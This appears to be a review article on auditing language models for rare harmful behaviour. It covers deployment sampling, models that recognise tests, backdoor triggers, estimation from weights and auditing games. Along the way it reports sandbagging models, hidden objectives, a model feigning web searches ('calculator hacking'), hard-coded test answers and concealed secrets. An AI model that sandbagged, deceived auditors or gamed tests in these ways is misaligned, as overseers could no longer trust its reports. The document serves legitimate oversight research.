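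After each release, they measured the same misbehaviours in real traffic. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right 54% of the time. However, for GPT-5.4, the only release they forecast before looking at the outcomes, the simulation was not significantly better overall than assuming that nothing would change, though it did better in the cases where something did change.

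The method found one new kind of misbehaviour in retrospect, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues conclude that a simulation would have revealed this before release. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur at a rate of about 0.003% or more, the rule-of-three limit for 100,000 samples, and their audit of real traffic found none.

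Privacy limits what such a sample covers. Williams and colleagues removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files. A person trying to make a nerve agent has a reason to prefer some of these excluded channels, and finding no failures in the remaining traffic puts no limit on how often the model fails in them.

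Outside auditors usually can't get private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute called WildChat, a set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 between ChatGPT models and people who got free access in return for letting researchers publish the transcripts. They had five newer OpenAI models write replies in about 100,000 of these conversations. In 95% of the comparisons, the rate of misalignment in the replies was within a factor of 11 of the rate in real traffic.

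That is accurate enough to tell common faults from rare ones, but not to certify a limit such as 0.003%. WildChat also contains mostly short chats, and 3% of the sampled conversations were just a greeting. For six kinds of misbehaviour that mainly involve tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Both papers come from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison with the company's private traffic.

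### Changing uses and agents

A sample of past conversations may not match future use, because the way people use a model changes. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more within the lifetime of one model than between that model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. They suggest using the most recent conversations. But a model that misbehaves whenever the prompt mentions a date after its release might still pass every test on old conversations and then fail constantly in use.

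Littlewood and Strigini point out that reliability also depends on who uses the program. The same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure for one environment into one for another. A hospital that adopts a general-purpose chatbot therefore cannot rely on an average over all the chatbot's users. If hospital staff send one request in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 contains about ten of theirs. Even if the audit finds no failures in those ten, the failure rate among hospital requests could still be 25%.

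For an agent, which carries out long tasks with tools, the distribution of inputs depends on the model. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and reads the results, so each of its actions affects its next input. If a new model opens a different file from the old one at the first step, the old model's recorded conversation no longer shows what the new model would have seen next. Running the new model on live systems would solve this, but could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent.

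Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed a third model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing. A better judge might still detect differences, and OpenAI had an unusually complete record of its own employees' code.

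Small differences between test and use can cause large forecasting errors. In their ChatGPT forecasts, Williams and colleagues expected calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They trace most of this error to differences between their test environment and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product's environment, the largest error for any misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

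### Users who choose the trigger

The rule of three assumes that failures occur by chance at some fixed rate. A billion clean requests to the model with the 128-bit trigger are good evidence that nobody will type the string by chance, but they don't help predict what the person who knows it will do.

The same applies to the bank. Suppose it tests 100,000 past applications and finds no suspicious approvals, which gives an upper limit of 0.003% on the rate of such approvals. If the dishonest contractor then sells altered applications to 200 of the next 100,000 customers, the backdoor determines 0.2% of decisions, almost 70 times the limit. The limit was correct for the old distribution of applications, which the contractor has since changed.

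A defender of sampling can answer that attackers are users too, so a sample of real traffic already contains their attempts. That is true of well-known jailbreaks, and replaying them on a new model is a sensible test. But attackers see how the new model responds and change their wording until something works, and the successful prompt may not resemble anything in the sample. Someone who holds a backdoor's key can also wait until the audit is over to use it.

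Restricting who can send inputs gives some protection. If a model reads only measurements from a factory's own sensors, an outsider has few ways to insert a trigger. A chatbot that accepts text from anyone, or an agent that reads web pages, does not have this protection.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a perfect sample of requests is misleading if the model behaves better because it recognises a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this recognition has already influenced behavioural test results for current models. According to the Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected tests 58% of the time and the slightly older Claude Opus 4.1 22%. These rates depend heavily on the choice of tests.

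Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own behaviour in ordinary tests, real conversations and replayed conversations, and asked it whether each record came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. Most tests seemed identifiable from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model or doing homework.

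They also searched the model's written reasoning for metagaming, which means reasoning about the oversight process. It occurred in 62% to 76% of samples from tests for scheming and cheating but in 0.12% of real conversations. The rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones on both measures and on a third, which counted explicit remarks about being in an alignment test.

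In the worst case, a model misbehaves only when it classifies a request as real. If it classifies 98.9% of an auditor's 100,000 test prompts as tests, only the other 1,100 can reveal misbehaviour. The upper limit on its failure rate for requests it classifies as real is then about 0.3%, rather than the 0.003% it would be if all 100,000 prompts were informative. With replayed conversations, the model would classify at most about 14% as tests, so at least 86,000 prompts would remain informative and the limit would be about 0.0035%.

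The experiment measured whether GPT-5.2 could identify tests when asked, not whether it would use this ability to hide misbehaviour. Replay removes the clues it seems to have relied on, but more capable models may notice others, such as an outdated news item or a simulated tool's slightly incorrect responses.

### Rare disasters and average harm

An audit limited to inputs users will send measures average harm, but a very rare disaster can dominate that average. An output that is ten million times as harmful as an ordinary error, and that occurs once in ten million requests, adds as much to the average as an ordinary error on every request. A sample of a million requests has only about a 10% chance of containing such an output, so the auditor will usually report an average that leaves out half or more of the harm.

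Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. They suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for this afterwards. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about chemistry and the model could give out a nerve-agent recipe only in those. A million chemistry conversations without a failure would put an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ on the failure rate among them, and 3 × 10⁻⁹ on the rate among all conversations. Reaching the same bound with ordinary sampling would take a billion conversations. The smaller sample is enough only if the recipe never appears outside chemistry conversations, which would be false if the model also gave it to someone who asked for it in a short story.

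Detecting rare failures also requires a very accurate checker. If the checker recognises only half of all failures, the rule-of-three limit doubles to 6/N. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, three billion replies produce 300,000 false alarms, and people have to review them to find out whether the sample contained any failures.

### Forecasting rare behaviours from a small sample

A sample with no failures can contain more information than the failure count, because some prompts are more likely to cause a failure than others. Jones and colleagues measure this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces a given harmful output. A model might refuse two prompts every time an auditor tries them, yet have a one in 1,000 chance of complying with one and a one in a billion chance of complying with the other.

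For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a helpful-only version of Claude write 100,000 prompts that asked how to make it. They calculated the probability that Claude models would respond with a particular harmful sentence. They used the ten highest probabilities among 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest among 10,000 to 90,000.

The forecast relies on a pattern in the riskiest prompts. Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third each time the share of prompts falls by another factor of ten. This gives 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, for the riskiest 0.01% and 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%, for the riskiest 0.001%. An auditor with 1,000 prompts could therefore forecast that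 the worst of 100,000 prompts will elicit the behavior about once in 60 attempts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies record highs and lows, gives conditions under which such a pattern holds.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all combinations of sample sizes and models. The method underestimated the value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

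*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also uses extreme value theory to forecast risks for new prompts. Its dataset has 309 requests with 25 paraphrases each, and it uses 30% of them to forecast the other 70%. This is a much easier test because the set being forecast is only a little more than twice as large as the set used to forecast it.

Auditors who can see output probabilities can make such forecasts with little compute, which is an argument for grey-box access. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion requests a day requires extrapolating by a factor of a million. They also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt.

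Forecasting works for failures that become gradually more likely as prompts get worse, as many accidental failures do. It cannot find a well-hidden backdoor such as the one with the 128-bit trigger, because even the riskiest prompts in the sample show no sign of it.

### Monitoring after release

Once a model is in use, the developer can monitor real traffic, including new uses and new attacks, instead of guessing the deployment distribution. Williams and colleagues repeat their measurements on real traffic after each release to check how accurate their forecasts were. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, which could warn a developer of a failure before it happens.

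Without such a warning, monitoring finds a failure only after it has occurred. Suppose a developer checks a random 1% of replies and recognises every failure among them. On average, the model will have failed 100 times by the time the developer catches one. This average is the same whether the model fails once in 1,000 requests or once in ten million, although the rarer failure takes longer to catch. If the failures are nerve-agent recipes, 100 people may have one by then. To prevent that, the developer would need a filter that checks every reply before the user sees it.

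The developer will usually try to repair the faults that monitoring finds. Littlewood and Strigini explain that these repairs bring diminishing returns because the most common faults appear first and the remaining ones are rarer. In their data from a command and control system, when testers had fixed 40 faults, they had run the program for 22 times its estimated mean time to the next failure. When they had fixed 130, they had run it for about 70 times the estimate at that point. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation.

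A repair can also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and Strigini argue that testers need a long failure-free run after the last repair before they can trust the program again. Retraining a language model can change its replies to many unrelated prompts. If a developer updates its model every month, the auditor can't simply add up clean samples from successive versions, and has to restart the sample count for the rule of three after each update.

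### Audits that a sample can settle

The reply works well for the hiring tool that scored 40,000 applicants last year. The auditor already has a sample of real use, the question concerns average scores, and few applicants know enough about the tool to manipulate it. The employer can also score people again if a gap between groups appears. The auditor still has to repeat the test as the applicants change, but doesn't need to examine applications that nobody would submit.

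Sampling can even establish high reliability when people rarely use a system and auditors can test it quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a month, and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, would need only about 16 days of testing to reach the aircraft standard. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

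Suppose a city uses a model to decide 10,000 parking appeals a year and wants to rule out an average of more than one serious error a year. About 30,000 sampled appeals with no serious errors would be enough. The model could process them in an afternoon, but the city would need three years of past appeals and someone to check all 30,000 decisions.

For a general-purpose chatbot, replayed traffic can give useful estimates of everyday faults, such as how often the model lies about its use of tools. But an auditor checking that the chatbot never gives out a nerve-agent recipe also needs to look for inputs that no sample of ordinary use contains, because a single failure could be disastrous and some people will deliberately try to cause one.

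## Estimating behaviour from the weights instead of by sampling

An auditor who has the weights may be able to calculate how often a model fails without waiting to see a failure. Suppose a model multiplies each of 100 input numbers by 0.1, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 6. The inputs are independent and follow a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variance of the total is then the sum of the squared weights:

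100 × 0.1² = 1

The total therefore follows a standard Gaussian distribution, which exceeds 6 with a probability of about 10⁻⁹. An auditor who reads the weights can calculate this with 100 multiplications and a table of the Gaussian distribution. An auditor who sends random inputs and sees only whether the alarm goes off has a 0.1% chance of seeing it go off in a million queries, and would need about 10¹¹ queries to estimate the probability to within 10%.

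Most networks are too complicated for an exact formula, but knowing part of their structure can still help. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a catastrophe occurs only if three conditions hold at once. If the conditions are independent and each holds for one input in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while sampling until a catastrophe occurs takes about 10¹⁸. But if the three conditions always held together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the conditions are independent, which has to come from inside the model.

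### Rare outputs of small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested this kind of estimate on three transformers, with one, two and four layers, that always chose the most probable next token. The prompts came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or strings of hexadecimal characters, in which each token was independent of the others. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (4.3 billion) prompts from each distribution and selected up to 256 tokens that it produced with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then allowed each estimation method about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. With so few runs, plain sampling almost never produces the selected token, so it does no better than guessing the same probability every time.

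Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts from a different distribution that makes the target token more likely and then corrects for the change. If a prompt has probability 10⁻¹² under the original distribution and 10⁻⁴ under the new one, each success with it counts as only 10⁻⁸ of a success. One method uses gradients to adjust the token probabilities at each position of the prompt separately. The other uses gradients to guide a random walk through the space of prompts, replacing one token at a time.

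The other two methods extrapolate from activations, without finding a prompt that produces the token. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score. The second records the final activations for 65,536 prompts and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the token.

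The table gives the typical factor by which each method missed the true probability, converted from the average squared errors on a logarithmic scale.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (plain sampling) | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Bell curve | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
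| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did best, but its estimates were still typically off by a factor of four or more. More samples improved the recombination method only up to a point, because the two parts of an activation are uncorrelated but not independent.

Wu and Hilton are nevertheless more interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that causes the behaviour. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but anyone who treats the hash as random can estimate the probability of each output as 2⁻²⁵⁶.

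The errors in the table are probably smaller than an auditor could achieve, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would have these probabilities in practice. The adjustment also hid that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens.

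Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into more common steps. For example, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ can be split into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The method starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better because recombination tends to overestimate. The new method relies on a fitted distribution of activations, so it may count activations that no prompt would produce.

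### Proofs that use an explanation

An estimate can be badly wrong without warning, which is a good reason to want a proof instead. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the weights and an explanation of how the model works, and calculates an accuracy the model is certain to reach on a given distribution. The aim is to get a high bound with little computation.

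Running the model on every possible list also gives a proof, but a long one, because there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Suppose an analyst discovers that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it. They can then check that the larger number in each of the 2,016 possible pairs attracts more attention, and that the model copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. They also have to put an upper bound on the effect of attention to the other numbers in the list.

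Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the model allowed more efficient proofs, and that explanations closer to what the model did gave tighter bounds. They call this evidence preliminary. They could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, and their models lacked other kinds of layer found in most language models.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". If an explanation leaves out 100 small terms, each of size 0.01, a proof must allow for all of them having the same sign and adding up to 1. If their signs are random, they typically add up to only about 0.1. Small gaps in the explanation can therefore make the bound useless for a larger model, even if they make little difference to what the model does. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with guarantees about typical cases.

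### The matching sampling principle

ARC takes this approach. Its estimates treat the unexplained parts of a network as random noise, and it proposes a standard for how accurate they should be. According to its matching sampling principle, each architecture M has an estimator G that can do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. For any weights θ, there must be an explanation π, at most about as long as θ, that lets G estimate the model's average output over random inputs x. For any tolerance ε, the estimator may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the model, and its error must satisfy

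E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

Here E is an average, Var is a variance, and c is a second, randomly chosen input that the estimator sees. The right-hand side is the average squared error from 1/ε² random samples. Without c, the explanation could contain the answer itself.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition but gives an example. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the estimator checks 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has no structural reason to expect the same output for the other inputs. ARC hopes an estimator that can match sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on trained networks, because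 they have more structure to exploit.

### Wide networks with random weights

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for fully connected networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs, without running the network on any input. As in the alarm example, each neuron in the first layer receives a Gaussian value whose variance can be calculated from the weights. If the value has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, a ReLU neuron's average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The next layer adds up many such outputs, so its neurons receive values that are nearly Gaussian. The method calculates the means and covariances of these values layer by layer until it reaches the output. More detailed versions also track statistics that measure how far the values depart from a Gaussian distribution.

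For networks of fixed depth and large width n, the method provably takes time proportional to n/ε² to reach an error of about ε, when ε is small enough. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². In tests on networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

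The method's advantage over sampling was especially clear for rare events. Using about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, it estimated the probability of events as rare as one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. With the same computation, plain sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for events that rare.

This is the clearest evidence so far that an auditor can learn more from the weights than from spending the same computation on queries. However, the comparison counts arithmetic operations, and Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the current programs often take longer to run than sampling. The four-layer network has about 330,000 weights, and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 has roughly 100,000 times as many.

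The assumption of random weights is a more serious limitation than size. Training can make particular departures from a Gaussian distribution important, and the method might ignore them. ARC suspects that the estimator will need "advice" about which departures to track, updated at each training step. The estimator also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, but an auditor of a chatbot usually has only a sample of conversations. Wu and colleagues list both problems as open.

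### The no-coincidence conjecture

The post *ARC's research agenda* objects that some of what a model knows, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack", has no deeper explanation. The matching sampling principle allows some such facts, because the explanation can be about as long as the weights. But ARC also needs surprising behaviour to have an explanation that fits within that length.

It bases this hope on an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs with this ending. If C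 behaved like a random permutation, the probability that none of them gave such an output would be about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason, such as one that reverses every bit. The conjecture is that a polynomial-time algorithm V exists that takes a circuit C and an explanation π and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit C with property P, V accepts some explanation whose length is polynomial in the size of C.
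- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no explanation.

Replacing 99% with 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that claims of the form "no input does this" always have short proofs. Most complexity theorists, as well as ARC, think NP = coNP is false.

The evidence for the conjecture is thin. ARC abandoned an early version about circuits that output 1 for every input, because many random circuits do that and a verifier could just test a few inputs. Researchers proved similar statements about counting triangles in random graphs and about some other problems, but ARC considers these too simple to be informative. Neyman, who works at ARC, reports that small reversible circuits with the property had very obvious structure when generated in one particular way. Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, according to the discussion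 under *A computational no-coincidence principle*. *refuting NCP* predicts that such principles hold for many "squishy systems" but not in general.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, treat the conjecture as an open question and propose a version for neural networks. They look for random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, so that a pattern across many inputs would be surprising. Networks with ReLU neurons qualify only if one subtracts the neuron's average output of about 0.4.

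They argue that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect AI models to contain some. This conclusion is too strong, because a few strange circuits that training would never produce could be enough to refute the conjecture.

Proving the conjecture would not give auditors a guarantee either. ARC describes circuits that leave the first n bits unchanged and have no visible structure in the rest. About 37% of these circuits have property P by chance. A verifier that checks only for structure has to accept all of them, including the 63% that lack it.

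### Explanations that an auditor cannot check

The conjecture is about whether explanations exist, but an auditor also has to find one. In a version of the matching sampling principle that ARC calls "train and explain", a second algorithm builds the explanation while monitoring the training, and takes about as long as the training does. This would suit a developer who wants to understand their own model.

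An outside auditor would have to trust whoever ran that algorithm, because the principle doesn't require the estimator to check the explanation. ARC considers a version with checkable explanations, but that version multiplies the time allowed by the number of weights. For Olmo 3, the estimate could take 32 billion times as long, and ARC doubts that this extra time would be feasible.

The backdoored model stores a 256-bit number that may or may not be the hash of a 128-bit trigger. An estimator that treats the hash as random will put the probability that a random string triggers the backdoor at 2⁻²⁵⁶. If the number is a trigger's hash, the true probability is at least 2⁻¹²⁸, more than 10³⁸ times higher. The auditor has no known feasible way to tell from the weights whether it is, but a complete record of how the developer made the model would show where the number came from. Wu and colleagues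 likewise expect estimates for trained or deliberately rigged networks to require access to the process that produced the weights.

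## Experiments that compare auditors with and without weight access

Access to a model's weights helps an audit only to the extent that people and tools can extract useful information from them. To measure this, researchers train a model to hide something, give auditors different kinds of access to the model, and count how often they discover what it is hiding.

### A hidden objective and four teams

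Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to exploit errors in the scoring system used for its own training, and to conceal this. Four teams that didn't know what the model was hiding then investigated it. As Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*, three of them found the objective. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

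The result therefore doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. With only four teams, the result could also be due to chance. If access had no effect and exactly one team failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team without access.

Weight access probably accounts for some of the success. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that the study found sparse autoencoders could recover the hidden objective, whereas asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into features that people may be able to interpret, so it needs white-box access. But this doesn't show how a team would have done with the weights and without the training data, or with the data and without the weights.

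Lamerton and Roger's experiment shows how much an auditor can learn from training data without the weights. They trained versions of Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to favour a particular politician in harmful ways, but only when a conversation met a narrow condition. The models did this in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition. Five kinds of fixed query test found nothing when the auditor didn't know which politician was involved, even if they knew the condition. When the auditor knew the politician's identity, the best test detected the behaviour in 17% of attempts on one model, and most of the other rates were lower. Each rate comes from only 30 replies, so the true rate could be as high as about 10% even where a test found nothing.

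Lamerton and Roger also had a language model read 100 random examples from the training data and rate how worrying each one was. It picked out harmful examples even when they made up a small part of the data, though less precisely as their share fell. At the lowest share tested, 3.125%, a sample of 100 contains about three harmful examples. If a backdoor depends on a few hundred documents among millions, a sample of that size would almost never include one, so the auditor would have to search all the data. They didn't test an auditor with access to the weights.

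### Models that hide their abilities

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, led by the UK AI Security Institute, to detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities in a test. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to identify which ones were sandbagging.

The two sandbaggers were versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Cedar imitated a much weaker 8-billion-parameter model on many tests unless the prompt began with a password. Oak underperformed only on computer-security puzzles, and only when its tool descriptions had the usual indentation. The other three were benign but odd. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages, and Yew was a copy of the 8-billion-parameter model with extra layers that did nothing.

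The blue team had the weights throughout, so the contest compares different uses of the weights rather than auditors with and without them. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but could not use gradients or train the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on up to 16 correct answers. To win, it had to estimate the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagger and 50% or less for each benign model.

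| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second, while tossing a coin for each would have got two or three right on average. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its estimates to meet the thresholds, which makes them unreliable as probabilities.

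Most of the team's mistakes in the first phase came from prompting. The team looked for prompts that raised a model's test scores by a suspicious amount, but many prompts helped benign models as much as sandbaggers, and Cedar improved less than Yew. The team also found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, because Cedar's errors looked like those of the weaker model it imitated.

The team also trained linear probes, which are simple activation classifiers, to distinguish honest from dishonest statements. The probes gave high deception scores for Cedar on many tests and would have improved the team's predictions. But they also reacted to double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

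Fine-tuning worked much better. The team took one correct answer to a test question, written by a stronger model, and trained the suspect model on it repeatedly. Cedar then did better than it did with its password, so the password was unnecessary. An auditor searching for the password with queries would have had little hope of finding it, because it was a string of special tokens that ordinary text doesn't contain. The team ran out of time to try fine-tuning on Oak's security puzzles. Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards, and Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

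However, a benign model can also learn from an example, so a higher score does not prove sandbagging. Baobab gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions. Nearly every model learned to avoid losing at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and the example showed which moves to make. Oak's gain was larger than the 13 points its password unlocked, so some of it probably came from learning too. Fine-tuning was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at identifying which models had been sandbagging.

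The rules favored internal methods by letting the red team train its models to defeat query-based tests but not tests that read activations. But they also barred the blue team from trying to work out which public model each suspect came from. This ruled out an easy use of the weights, since Yew's layers would have matched those of the 8-billion-parameter model, which the team also had.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

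AuditBench compares tools on many more models, 56 in total. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each one from Llama 3.3, again with 70 billion parameters, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, and then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to admit to it.

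The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In all 13 set-ups it could chat with the model and set the model's instructions, and in 12 of them it also had an extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set-up and made ten guesses each time. An investigation counted as a success if any of the guesses was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with chat alone and in 51.6% to 58.0% with the three best tools, all of which needed only query access. One tool let the audited model continue a raw text without the usual chat format, another had it write the user's side of a conversation, and the third set the opening words of its reply. With each tool, a second language model wrote up to 100 different prompts at once, ran them all, and gave the agent the results.

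The five white-box tools included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Among models with the weaker concealment training, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those that had learned their behaviour from documents, but made almost no difference on those trained with conversations. On models with the stronger concealment training, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with the tools than with chat alone.

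Whether white-box tools helped depended on the hidden behaviour. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In one such model, the agent found this scepticism in only one of 16 attempts with chat, but in 8 with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with each of two query tools. For the models that favoured Anthropic's staff, none of the white-box tools helped. When the agent had these models write user messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

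The best query tools had more help than the white-box tools, so these results don't prove that queries are better than weights. When the agent wrote its own prompts for the same three techniques, it succeeded in only about 35% of attempts, no more than with chat alone. The improvement came from the second model and its large batches of prompts. No white-box tool let the agent direct a batch of new prompts. Three of the five always reported on the same 50 general prompts, even if the agent had a good idea of what to look for. The limit on the agent's effort also didn't count the tools' output, so an attempt with a query tool could involve far more runs of the suspect model.

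Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to tests. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about coding. A more capable auditor might get more from the same tool. Some of the query tools need more access than a public chat page provides, since an ordinary user can't remove the chat format or write the first words of the model's reply.

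### Secrets that a model uses but denies

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three models to use a piece of information without admitting that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, another answered questions as if it knew the user's sex, and the third followed instructions encoded in the prompt. The first two were based on Gemma 2 9B and the third on Llama 3.3 70B.

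Cywiński and colleagues used a smaller language model as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess the secret from a single exchange. They gave it either extra information from the suspect model's activations or a reply to a specially designed prompt, and measured how much each improved its guesses compared with seeing only an ordinary prompt and reply.

In ordinary conversations, information from the activations made the auditor's guesses much better in most cases. As a check, Cywiński and colleagues extracted the same kind of information from the original models, before they had learned any secret. This information didn't help, except slightly with the encoded instructions, which the original Llama could already partly decode.

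When the prompts asked for the secret directly, query methods did best. Fixing the opening words of the reply, or having the model write the user's next message, gave success rates above 90% for the user's sex and the encoded instructions. Reading the activations helped less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the activations may contain little trace of it. None of the methods worked well for the secret word under direct questioning, although the query methods did better when combined with a request for the word in another language.

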